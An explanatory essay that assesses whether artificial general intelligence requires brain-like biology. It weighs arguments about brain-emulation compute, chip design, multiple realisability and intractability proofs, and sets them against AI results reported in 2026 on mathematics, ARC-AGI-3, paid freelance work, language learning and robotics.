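The simulation used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. Its neurons were simple and all of one kind, and its wiring was only approximate. It matched broad patterns in brain scans, at rest and during a visual task, but had nothing like a person's abilities. This is good evidence that having as many neurons as a brain and the computing power to run them is not enough to produce intelligence.

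Programs can reduce data traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built from chips that work this way, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. The savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and detailed models of membrane channels are hard to run this way because their values change continuously. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists the lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware, as the main obstacle to copying a brain.

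### Twenty watts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. How the brain's efficiency compares with the chip's depends on how many FLOP/s it takes to match the brain, though people often cite such power figures as proof that the brain is far more efficient. If it takes 10¹⁵, the brain does 35 times as much per watt as the chip, and if it takes 10¹⁷, the brain does 3,500 times as much. If it takes 10¹³, the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain.

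The difference is larger for learning. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, drawing 70 megawatts for the chips alone, would use that much in three minutes, and training a leading model takes weeks or months. But developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

Energy mainly affects how much AGI would cost to run. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs 7 cents an hour, and for 100 of them it costs $7. A system that drew 6 megawatts would use $600 of electricity an hour, which is more than most human workers earn but could still be worthwhile for some research. High energy use could delay AGI or limit how many copies run at once, but it wouldn't make AGI impossible.

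### Are chips too flat?

In *The Dimensionality Gap*, Mishra (2026) argues that the physical design of present chips is the real obstacle. Ordinary chips are flat, run on a clock and keep most of their data in separate memory, whereas the brain is three-dimensional and its neurons fire without a shared clock. Mishra describes three barriers to emulating a brain on such chips: communication, memory speed and energy.

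The communication barrier comes from geometry. Imagine cutting a network of N units in half and counting how many connections can cross the cut. On a flat chip, the cut is a line, with room for a number of wires proportional to N^(1/2). In a solid block, the cut is a surface, with room for N^(2/3). Dividing one by the other gives

N^(2/3) / N^(1/2) = N^(1/6)

A flat chip therefore falls further behind as the network grows. Mishra multiplies this by the average neuron's 7,000 connections to get the extra data movements needed at each step.

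Mishra's geometry is sound, but his numbers contain mistakes. He gives N^(1/6) as 660 for 86 billion neurons, but it is about 66, so his estimate of the extra movements is ten times too high. His abstract also gives a different formula, N^(2/3) multiplied by the number of connections, which would make the barrier about 300,000 times higher than the one he derives.

A factor of 66 is also less serious than it sounds, because one wire can take turns carrying the signals of a great many neurons. An axon carries at most a few hundred spikes a second, while a wire on a chip can carry billions of bits. In a data centre, cables and optical fibres also connect the chips in three dimensions.

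Mishra's second barrier is the speed of memory. With 7,000 connections per neuron, one spike per second and 8 bytes per update, a brain model would have to move about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second, roughly 1,400 times as many as one H100 chip can move. But 1,400 chips together could move data that fast. Mishra rightly adds that scattered data may reduce a chip's memory speed to 1–10% of its maximum, which would raise the number of chips needed to between 14,000 and 140,000. That is a very large machine, but companies have already built clusters of 100,000 H100s.

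The energy estimate of up to 6 megawatts assumes that an H100 uses 60 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Dividing the chip's 700 watts by its speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives only 0.7 picojoules. The higher figure might be realistic if the chip spends about 99% of its time waiting for data, but that would be the memory problem again, not a separate barrier.

Mishra himself describes the barriers as minimum resource requirements, not proofs of impossibility, and accepts that 10,000 to a million GPUs could overcome them. He considers this impractical and proposes stacked chips connected by light instead of electrical wires. Such hardware could greatly reduce the resources needed for brain emulation.

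The argument would apply to AGI only if general intelligence required something like the brain's pattern of connections. Mishra doesn't claim that it does, and says he has not considered other routes, such as larger language models. AI developers can choose networks that suit a flat chip, with regular layers that reuse data and send relatively few messages over long distances, instead of copying a network suited to a three-dimensional brain.

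## Whether function can be separated from biological detail

An engineer who replaces an astrocyte with a counter, or the brain's three-dimensional wiring with regular layers, relies on functional abstraction. So far, the evidence for this approach concerns individual mechanisms. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it could work for the whole brain. Some think other hardware could do anything a brain does. Others think the brain's functions depend too closely on its chemistry for that, or that no computer could ever reproduce them.

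### Turing's answer about continuous signals

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines through conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous, so a small error in measuring the size of one nerve impulse might make a large difference to the size of the next. A digital computer moves between separate states, so it might seem unable to imitate a brain.

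Turing agreed that continuous and digital machines differ, but argued that the judge couldn't take advantage of the difference. His example was the differential analyser, which calculated with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what such a machine would print, but it could give the right sort of answer. If the judge asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random from values between 3.12 and 3.16, picking 3.14 slightly more than half the time.

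This reply is enough for someone who wants a machine that performs like an analyser, but not for someone who needs to know what one particular analyser will print next. The second problem is closer to that of copying a particular brain.

### One function, many forms

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) places Turing's view of the mind at the computational level because his test depends only on which outputs follow from which inputs.

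Sorting a list of numbers is a simple example. One procedure, bubble sort, repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers and swaps those in the wrong order. Another, merge sort, splits the list into halves, sorts each half and combines them. Both give the same result, but for 1,000 numbers bubble sort can need about 500,000 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues point out in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people could carry out either procedure. They are among the strongest critics of AGI, so both sides of the debate accept this point.

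Philosophers call the general idea multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines it as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, such as pain. In 1967 Hilary Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that different creatures share some psychological properties but realise them in different physical forms. If he was right, a mental state can't simply be a particular state of the human brain.

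According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, later philosophers questioned whether multiple realisability is as common as Putnam assumed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that his examples compare minds in general terms but brains in fine detail. A person and an octopus may both feel pain in a general sense, but at that level their brains also have much in common. A more detailed comparison shows differences between their brains, but might also show differences between their pains. This is a good objection to using pain as evidence, but it has little bearing on AGI, which is defined in general terms by what a system can do.

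Separating function from biological detail also requires deciding which functions to keep. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes six that every adaptive system needs: regulating its energy, selecting what to respond to, judging things as good or bad for it, locating itself, distinguishing itself from its surroundings, and adjusting to experience. He left out functions that he could break down into others, such as escaping from a predator, which combines judging, locating, selecting and mobilising energy. Page suggests that some failures of current AI, including catastrophic forgetting, may occur because the systems lack some of these functions. But he chose the functions because survival requires them, and he finds them even in amoebae, so the list is a poor guide to what else general intelligence needs.

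### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Even if other materials could perform the brain's functions, networks of simple units might be unable to. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and several other mathematicians proved in versions published around 1989, answers part of this worry. Take any continuous function g whose inputs stay within fixed limits, and any error ε greater than zero. A network with one hidden layer then exists for which

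|g(x) − Σⱼ vⱼ f(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)| < ε for every input x within those limits

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and constant of hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight of its connection to the output. Almost any non-polynomial f will work.

With a single input, it is easy to see why. If f turns negative numbers into zero, the combination

f(x) − 2f(x − 1) + f(x − 2)

makes a triangular bump that starts at x = 0, reaches a height of 1 at x = 1 and returns to zero at x = 2. A network can place many such bumps side by side and give each its own height, which joins any set of points with straight lines. Narrower bumps follow a curve more closely.

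The theorem sets no upper limit on how many units the network needs. Covering the possible inputs with a grid of ten values per input takes 10 points for one input, 10¹⁰ for ten inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a picture with 1,000 pixels. Many useful functions have a structure that lets a network use far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't identify those functions. Much the same guarantee could hold for a large enough table of stored answers, which nobody considers a practical route to AGI.

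The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Training relies only on examples, so it may produce poor weights, or weights that fit the examples but fail on other inputs. Even fitting the examples can be hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of just three on-off units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that, under a standard assumption, no method can do it quickly in every case as the number of inputs grows.

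The theorem is therefore a good answer to the claim that simple units can't represent what some part of the brain computes. But it doesn't address the discovery claim, which is about whether people will find the network.

### Kokotajlo's comparison with flight

Optimists about finding such a network often cite precedent. Kokotajlo pairs an imaginary debate about AI with a matching one about flying machines in the late 1800s. Aeroplanes flew even though much of what his sceptic about flight says was true. The sceptic points out that birds flap, while the machines have fixed wings and propellers. The sceptic adds that flight might depend on how air seeps between feathers, or on tiny eddies that a bird senses and corrects for, and that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing.

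The optimist about flight says that the important variable is an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that a flying machine should follow within a few years of engines matching bird muscle. Kokotajlo began writing this argument from intuition and then checked the Wright brothers' engine, whose ratio was indeed close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines. The ratio had risen over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. The data were incomplete, and many of the steam engine figures used the weight of a whole locomotive, which made those engines look slightly worse than they were.

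Kokotajlo had heard that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and tested designs in wind tunnels. He concluded that this determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. With engines 100 times as powerful for their weight, people could have flown in a crude craft with a rotor at each end, using much less insight. He claims that more power makes a working design easier to find, not that it makes a bad design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with such an engine.

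He suggests that the corresponding variables for AI are network size and training time. The milestone that corresponds to bird muscle is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

The comparison also needs an explanation of why brains are so intricate if something simpler would do. Besides the cost of carrying and feeding a larger brain, Kokotajlo gives four reasons:

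- Evolved things are usually hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do a similar job. Engineers still lacked a comprehensive theory of flapping flight long after they had aeroplanes.
- Evolution can't cheaply give an animal more experience to learn from, because a longer childhood means more chances to be eaten. It does better to build in instincts.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so clever refinements cost it little extra.
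- An animal with a simple, general brain might be very capable but have no particular interest in surviving or reproducing. Much of the brain's inborn complexity may supply motives, not ability.

The last reason fits Byrnes's view that the brain's inborn circuits for drives are separate from the parts that learn.

Kokotajlo describes flight as weak evidence that AGI will arrive soon after the milestone, because it is only one case. He wanted someone to study other attempts to design something with an obvious biological counterpart. He thought the evidence would be strong if flight turned out to be typical.

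### Where the comparison could fail

Engineers have reproduced some biological functions by cruder means, but not others. Some bacteria use a complicated enzyme to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. Since 1913, factories have made ammonia without the enzyme, by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at high temperature and pressure. But no factory can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials, which a bacterium can do in less than an hour.

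A more serious weakness of the analogy is that an aeroplane does only one of the things a bird does. It can't land on a twig, find its own fuel or repair its wings, and passengers don't need it to. AGI has to do roughly everything a capable person can do cognitively, so it may be more like a machine that has to do most of what a bird does. Engineers can bypass biological detail much more easily for one function than for all of them at once.

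The comparison also depends on knowing which variable matters. Power-to-weight ratio means the same thing for an engine and a muscle, and physics explains why it limits flight. Nobody has such a measure for intelligence. If a brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it performs between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations in 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the central value of 10²⁴, so by this measure developers passed the brain's scale in about 2023. Yet the largest models of late 2025 still had at most a hundredth as many parameters as a brain has synapses. Kokotajlo deliberately left both "size" and "training time" vague.

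The comparison shows that a long list of unexplained biological details can coexist with an easy engineering solution, but not that AGI has one.

### Cao's objection: functions that chemistry ties together

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues that Putnam's bet looks much worse now that neuroscientists know more about what brains do. A mental state's function consists of what causes it and what it causes. Anything that performs this function needs the physical properties to do so, and fewer materials have those properties when the function is more demanding. For example, nobody could make a working brain out of green materials, even though being greyish pink is not one of the brain's functions.

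Cao's criticism extends to a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Zenon Pylyshyn suggested in 1980 that the person would probably go on talking as before. This assumes that a neuron's inputs and outputs are simple enough for a chip to handle. But neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue, and to signals from glia. Neurons also change as they work, which affects how they respond later. A chip would have to do all this at the right speed.

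Some brain chemicals also evolved to have several functions. ATP is both a fuel and a signal, as the zebrafish experiments showed, and dopamine affects blood flow as well as learning. A chip that ran on electricity would lack this connection between using energy and sending a signal unless engineers deliberately recreated it. Cao adds that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing power. A brain simulation could therefore be possible in theory but require more time and space than are available.

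This is a strong objection to replacing neurons one by one, because each chip has to interact with living neighbours, but a weaker objection to building a machine with no living parts. If no unit in the machine responds to nitric oxide, an engineer can leave out the gas and reproduce whatever it did for the whole system in another way. Cao could answer that the machine's functional organisation would then differ from the brain's, so it might not have the same mental states. That may be true, but AGI doesn't need the same mental states.

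Her own distinctions support this. She notes that an answer is the same whether a system speaks it or displays it on a screen, but that this doesn't show that different systems could share the process behind it. For AGI, however, any process that reliably produces good answers is enough. Cao is also "agnostic, or even optimistic" about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and counts some artificial networks as relatively successful examples. Her doubts are mainly about the whole collection of states and processes that make up an ordinary mind.

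The main question is whether general intelligence depends on that whole collection. If a machine can combine separate capacities through their outputs, the entangled chemistry may not matter. But if reasoning in unfamiliar situations depends on many interactions between chemistry, energy use and learning, success with narrow tasks could be a misleading sign of progress towards general intelligence. Cao gives good reasons to expect such interactions in brains, but those reasons are not evidence that any cognitive task requires the interactions.

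If she is right, a silicon copy that preserved all of a brain's functional detail might be physically impossible. Scientists could still explain the brain, though they would have to include much more of its chemistry. Her argument doesn't rule out AGI.

Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, makes a more popular version of the objection, arguing that the brain's signals are too chemically complex, too slow and too bound up with the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. But a program running on a chip that uses yes-or-no logic isn't limited to yes-or-no quantities. It can use binary digits to represent a slowly changing chemical concentration as precisely as the programmer wants. Campero and colleagues point out that critics who say there is more to the brain than spikes may mean different things. They may mean that the material matters, that the process must be continuous, or that the process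 is too demanding for digital computers. They may also mean only that the right algorithm is more complicated than people thought, which is not an objection to computers.

### Landgrebe and Smith's two arguments

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible in principle on mathematical grounds. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine and say that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

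Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but argue that nobody can use those laws to predict what it will do, because it is a complex system. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features they have in mind. The system's parts and boundaries change over time. How the parts interact depends on their kind. Several physical forces act at once. Averaging over the system's possible states doesn't give the path it will take. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its relation to its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic, so small errors grow.

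The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs two arguments from their work. Both use the idea of an adequate model, one whose predictions are accurate enough for people to rely on in the situation where they need it. (Landgrebe and Smith's full term is "adequate and synoptic".) The coping argument is:

1. Computers cannot adequately model some complex systems.
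2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains are computers, people cope if and only if their brains adequately model some of those complex systems around them.
4. Therefore, brains are not computers.

The emulation argument starts from the same premise:

1. Computers cannot adequately model some complex systems.
2. The brain is one of those systems.
3. If computers cannot adequately model the brain, they cannot emulate it closely enough for whole brain emulation.
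4. If computers cannot emulate it that closely, brains are not computers.
5. Therefore, brains are not computers.

To conclude from this that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith also need the premise that emulating the human nervous system in software is the only way to build AGI. They consider other routes in the book and reject them.

### Simon's reply

Simon has doubts about the premise that computers can't adequately model some complex systems, but he mostly sets it aside. Approximations can be good enough even where exact solutions are out of reach, as in his example of NASA's recent missions to asteroids. However, orbits are much more regular than brains, so the missions are weak evidence that computers can adequately model brains.

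His main reply to the coping argument is that "cope" has two meanings. It could mean handling complex systems, such as weather and stock markets, as well as people would if they could predict them reliably. People don't cope with hurricanes or crashes in that sense. It could also mean getting by with rough and often mistaken guesses, which people do, but a computer could do that too without an adequate model. Computer models are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

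Simon finds a similar ambiguity in "emulate". Emulating a hurricane could mean predicting when and where a particular one will reach land, or only producing a simulated storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. The second is possible even where the first is not. Likewise, a model might fail to predict what one person will do next and still have human-level intelligence. This is close to Turing's point that a digital computer can give the right sort of answer without matching a particular analyser.

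Landgrebe and Smith could make a weaker claim, that human intelligence depends on the brain's complexity, so a machine would need all seven features too. Simon replies that the goal is a system with human-level intelligence, not one as complex as a person. He also thinks computers can have these features. For instance, artificial networks change as they train, and their training can be chaotic or nearly so. Simple rules can produce very complex patterns in a simulated world. He agrees that how people use their own complexity is an important open question.

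*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that modelling the brain is impractical with current mathematics. It also suggests that a perfect model may be unnecessary and even unhelpful.

The argument against emulation would rule out AGI only if AGI required emulation, and that premise is the weakest part of the case. Developers train networks to do tasks and do not start from a model that predicts a brain. If the argument works, it rules out a copy that keeps matching one person's behaviour exactly, but not the looser kind that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed, whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. It also leaves room for explaining the brain, since meteorologists can explain how hurricanes form without knowing where each one will go.

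### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody could build it in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person and can learn only from examples of what people do.

Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. Ingenia can collect examples from a source D, which captures how people behave in different situations, and must find a program A no longer than some limit K. The program succeeds if

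Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of binary digits needed to describe the situation. If people might show two out of eight behaviours, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and the program has to beat that by only a small margin, ε(n). This margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail often, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

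These conditions are generous, since the data contain no errors or bias, a suitable program exists, and Ingenia may use any present or future learning method. Van Rooij and her colleagues still conclude that the problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow faster than any fixed power of n. For example, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 1,000 steps when n is 10 but about 10³⁰ when n is 100.

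Their proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara's work in 2022 implies that this is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

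1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run it several times and test each resulting program on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

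Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which can look human in casual tests but will behave differently from people in a vast number of situations. They add that engineers couldn't avoid the problem by learning each mental capacity separately and then combining them, because that would also be a fast method.

### What the proof leaves out

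Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that one such proof changes the meaning of its term D. D first describes human behaviour, but in the second step it becomes any source of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew in a general form, and leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from.

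To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet artificial networks do it well. It would even imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level is intractable, although that task is trivial.

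Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that an arbitrary source lacks. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce random strings of letters. By contrast, a source that scrambles its inputs with a cryptographic function is unlearnable, because programmers design such functions to be unpredictable. People can carry out these functions by hand, but they usually need pen and paper, and a learner that saw the intermediate steps might find the task much easier. The training data may also already contain the instructions as computer code.

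A learning method can also start with useful assumptions, called inductive biases. Networks designed for images, for example, are built on the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. No assumption helps with every possible source, but the right one can make a particular source easy to learn. In the extreme case, a method that already contained the finished program could output it without using any data. A fast method therefore always exists for a single fixed target, and the difficulty is finding it.

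Children are another reason to doubt that the proof applies to human behaviour. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child is a physical system that learns to behave like other people from a feasible amount of experience. Inborn structure helps children learn, but the proof lets Ingenia use any method, including one with similar structure built in.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and people may never find the right inductive biases for AGI. This is a version of the discovery claim, and the proof adds no evidence for it. AI systems' errors aren't good evidence for the theorem either, because an imperfect learner would also make errors on a problem that better methods could solve.

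Even a repaired proof would not rule out AGI, because it would apply only to learning to act like a person from records of what people do. A project to copy a brain would use a scan of its structure, which gives much more direct information about the program inside. A developer could also try to reach AGI by rewarding a system for solving problems, whether or not it solves them as a person would. A chess program trained this way can win with moves that no person would have chosen. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that their result leaves scientists free to explain the mind, and they want to use ideas from computing to do so.

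## What artificial networks achieve without the biology

The arguments about emulation and intractability leave open whether networks of simple units can reach AGI. What these networks can do is more direct evidence of whether they lack something essential. By December 2026, AI systems built on them had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could do about two-fifths of a sample of freelance projects at least as well as a professional. As far as is publicly known, the leading systems contain nothing modelled on dendrites or glia. However, they also rely on ordinary software, including programs that the models write and run themselves.

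### Proofs, unfamiliar games and paid work

In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. The problem is whether every linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than a single point or the whole space. Claude constructed a transformation that doesn't. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

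The models can't have recalled these proofs from their training data, because nobody had found them before. But mathematics suits current training methods unusually well, since a computer can often check an answer and reward the model for being right. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, suspects that recent models do best where answers can be verified and will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

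ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, but at launch the leading models scored under 1%. In July ARC Prize still described the games as easy for people and hard for AI. Two months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra raised these scores to 70.3% and 100%.

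The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one it also keeps its earlier hidden reasoning, and software condenses long sessions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same two changes raised an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Much of the apparent inability to reason about new situations therefore came from losing track of earlier reasoning.

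The score also depends on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and used the median number of actions among those who completed a level as the human baseline. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. ARC Prize still doesn't call GPT-6 Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

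The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as at least as good as the professional's. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model still fell short on most projects, so this is not evidence that AGI has arrived, but a sixteenfold rise in 13 months makes it hard to argue that networks of simple units had reached their limit.

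### Checking the 2011 forecast

Allen and Greaves argued in 2011 that nobody could write software with human-level intelligence without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They illustrated how narrow AI was with a chess program that couldn't use its skill to play other games, and a medical program with immense knowledge of the body that couldn't deduce that a tightrope walker would have a great sense of balance. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, shogi and Go, though it trained a separate network for each. Current language models can easily make the inference about the tightrope walker.

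Their description of brain science has held up much better. Fifteen years later, researchers still have no connectome of a whole mammal and no agreed account of how the cortex learns. Allen and Greaves were also right that AI needed new approaches, since the transformer dates only from 2017. They were wrong to expect slow progress in brain science to hold back AI. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected within days that matching the brain doesn't require understanding it. He was thinking of scanning and simulating a brain, which still hasn't happened, but his objection applies equally well to training a network.

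Nobody can yet check their prediction that no singularity will occur by 2045. But the results of 2026 are strong evidence against their guess that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

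The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition held since 2023, tests how much of this gap better design can close. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in one category and 10 million in another. The organisers found that the best 2023 entries did better on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. After training on 100 million words, it picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time, close to the 89% that individual people typically score. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, it scored only about 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

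An ordinary network can learn most of English grammar from the number of words a child encounters, but not much about the world they describe. The winning methods came from engineering rather than biology. Many entrants in 2023 tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from simple to complex, which mostly failed. The 2024 entries did better the more computing power they used, partly because they reread the same text many times. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the data, which is still more repetition than a child gets.

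Children also see, touch and ask questions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Llama 3's training text is only about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, at about 4 bytes per token. Comparing this with the data a child receives through the eyes is less favourable to AI than it looks, because successive images from the eye are nearly identical and blind children learn language about as well as sighted ones.

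Wai Keen Vong and his colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said. The network learned to link some words to objects. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This falls far short of a two-year-old's language, but the recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours.

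No experiment has traced children's advantage to a mechanism that artificial networks lack. Glia are a reasonable candidate because mice with human glia learned faster, but nobody has shown that a network with an astrocyte-like part needs 100,000 times fewer words. If much of the learning happened through evolution, as Zador proposes, then comparing children with a newly initialised network would be unfair. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that a trained network is the fairer comparison, since a model that needed vast amounts of training data could then learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a typical person. The data gap would still be a serious problem in subjects with little training data, such as a rare craft or a new science.

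### Learning on the job

AI systems are also weak at learning from the work they do. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of ten points for storing long-term memories.

A network that keeps updating its weights can suffer catastrophic forgetting, and it can also lose its ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and their colleagues (2024) showed this second problem by training a network on thousands of image classification tasks in a row, each with two categories. With one choice of settings, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. They fixed this by constantly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values, so the cause was not a limit on what simple units can learn.

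The case that artificial networks are missing a biological mechanism is stronger for catastrophic forgetting. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and her colleagues taught mice to run on a rotating rod, then used light to shrink the synapses that had recently grown. The mice lost much of the new skill but kept an older one that used different synapses. Brains also appear to stabilise some synapses for months or years, which may protect old memories while other synapses change.

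James Kirkpatrick and his colleagues at DeepMind borrowed this idea in 2017. After a network learned task A, their method estimated how important each weight was to it. While the network learned task B, training minimised

error on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after task A, Fᵢ is its importance to A, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 1.25 if its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1. The network therefore stores new learning mainly in weights that the old task hardly uses. The method let one network learn several Atari games in sequence, though not as well as separate networks for each game.

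This is one of the few cases where a brain mechanism suggested a fix for a known weakness of AI. It also shows that engineers may need little of the biology, because one extra number per weight replaces whatever proteins stabilise a synapse. It is still difficult to decide which weights to protect when tasks have no clear boundaries, and to keep protecting them for years without running out of weights that can still change.

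### Physical skill

Robots lag furthest behind people in everyday physical work. In late 2025 the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR challenge, which sets 50 household tasks for a simulated robot, earned 26% of the available credit. That figure is a year old, and scores on other tests from the same period have since risen steeply. But developers have no data on touch and muscle control comparable to the internet's text, and practising in the real world is slow and leads robots to break things.

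Ordinary artificial networks can do very well at tasks they can practise in a simulator. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a self-flying racing drone, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The network that chose its movements had only two hidden layers of 128 units each, and learned by trial and error in simulation. The researchers then used a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulation. Swift's skill was narrow, since it had only one course to learn and could not recover from a crash, whereas human pilots sometimes could. Still, fast, precise movement does not seem to require neurons with dendrites.

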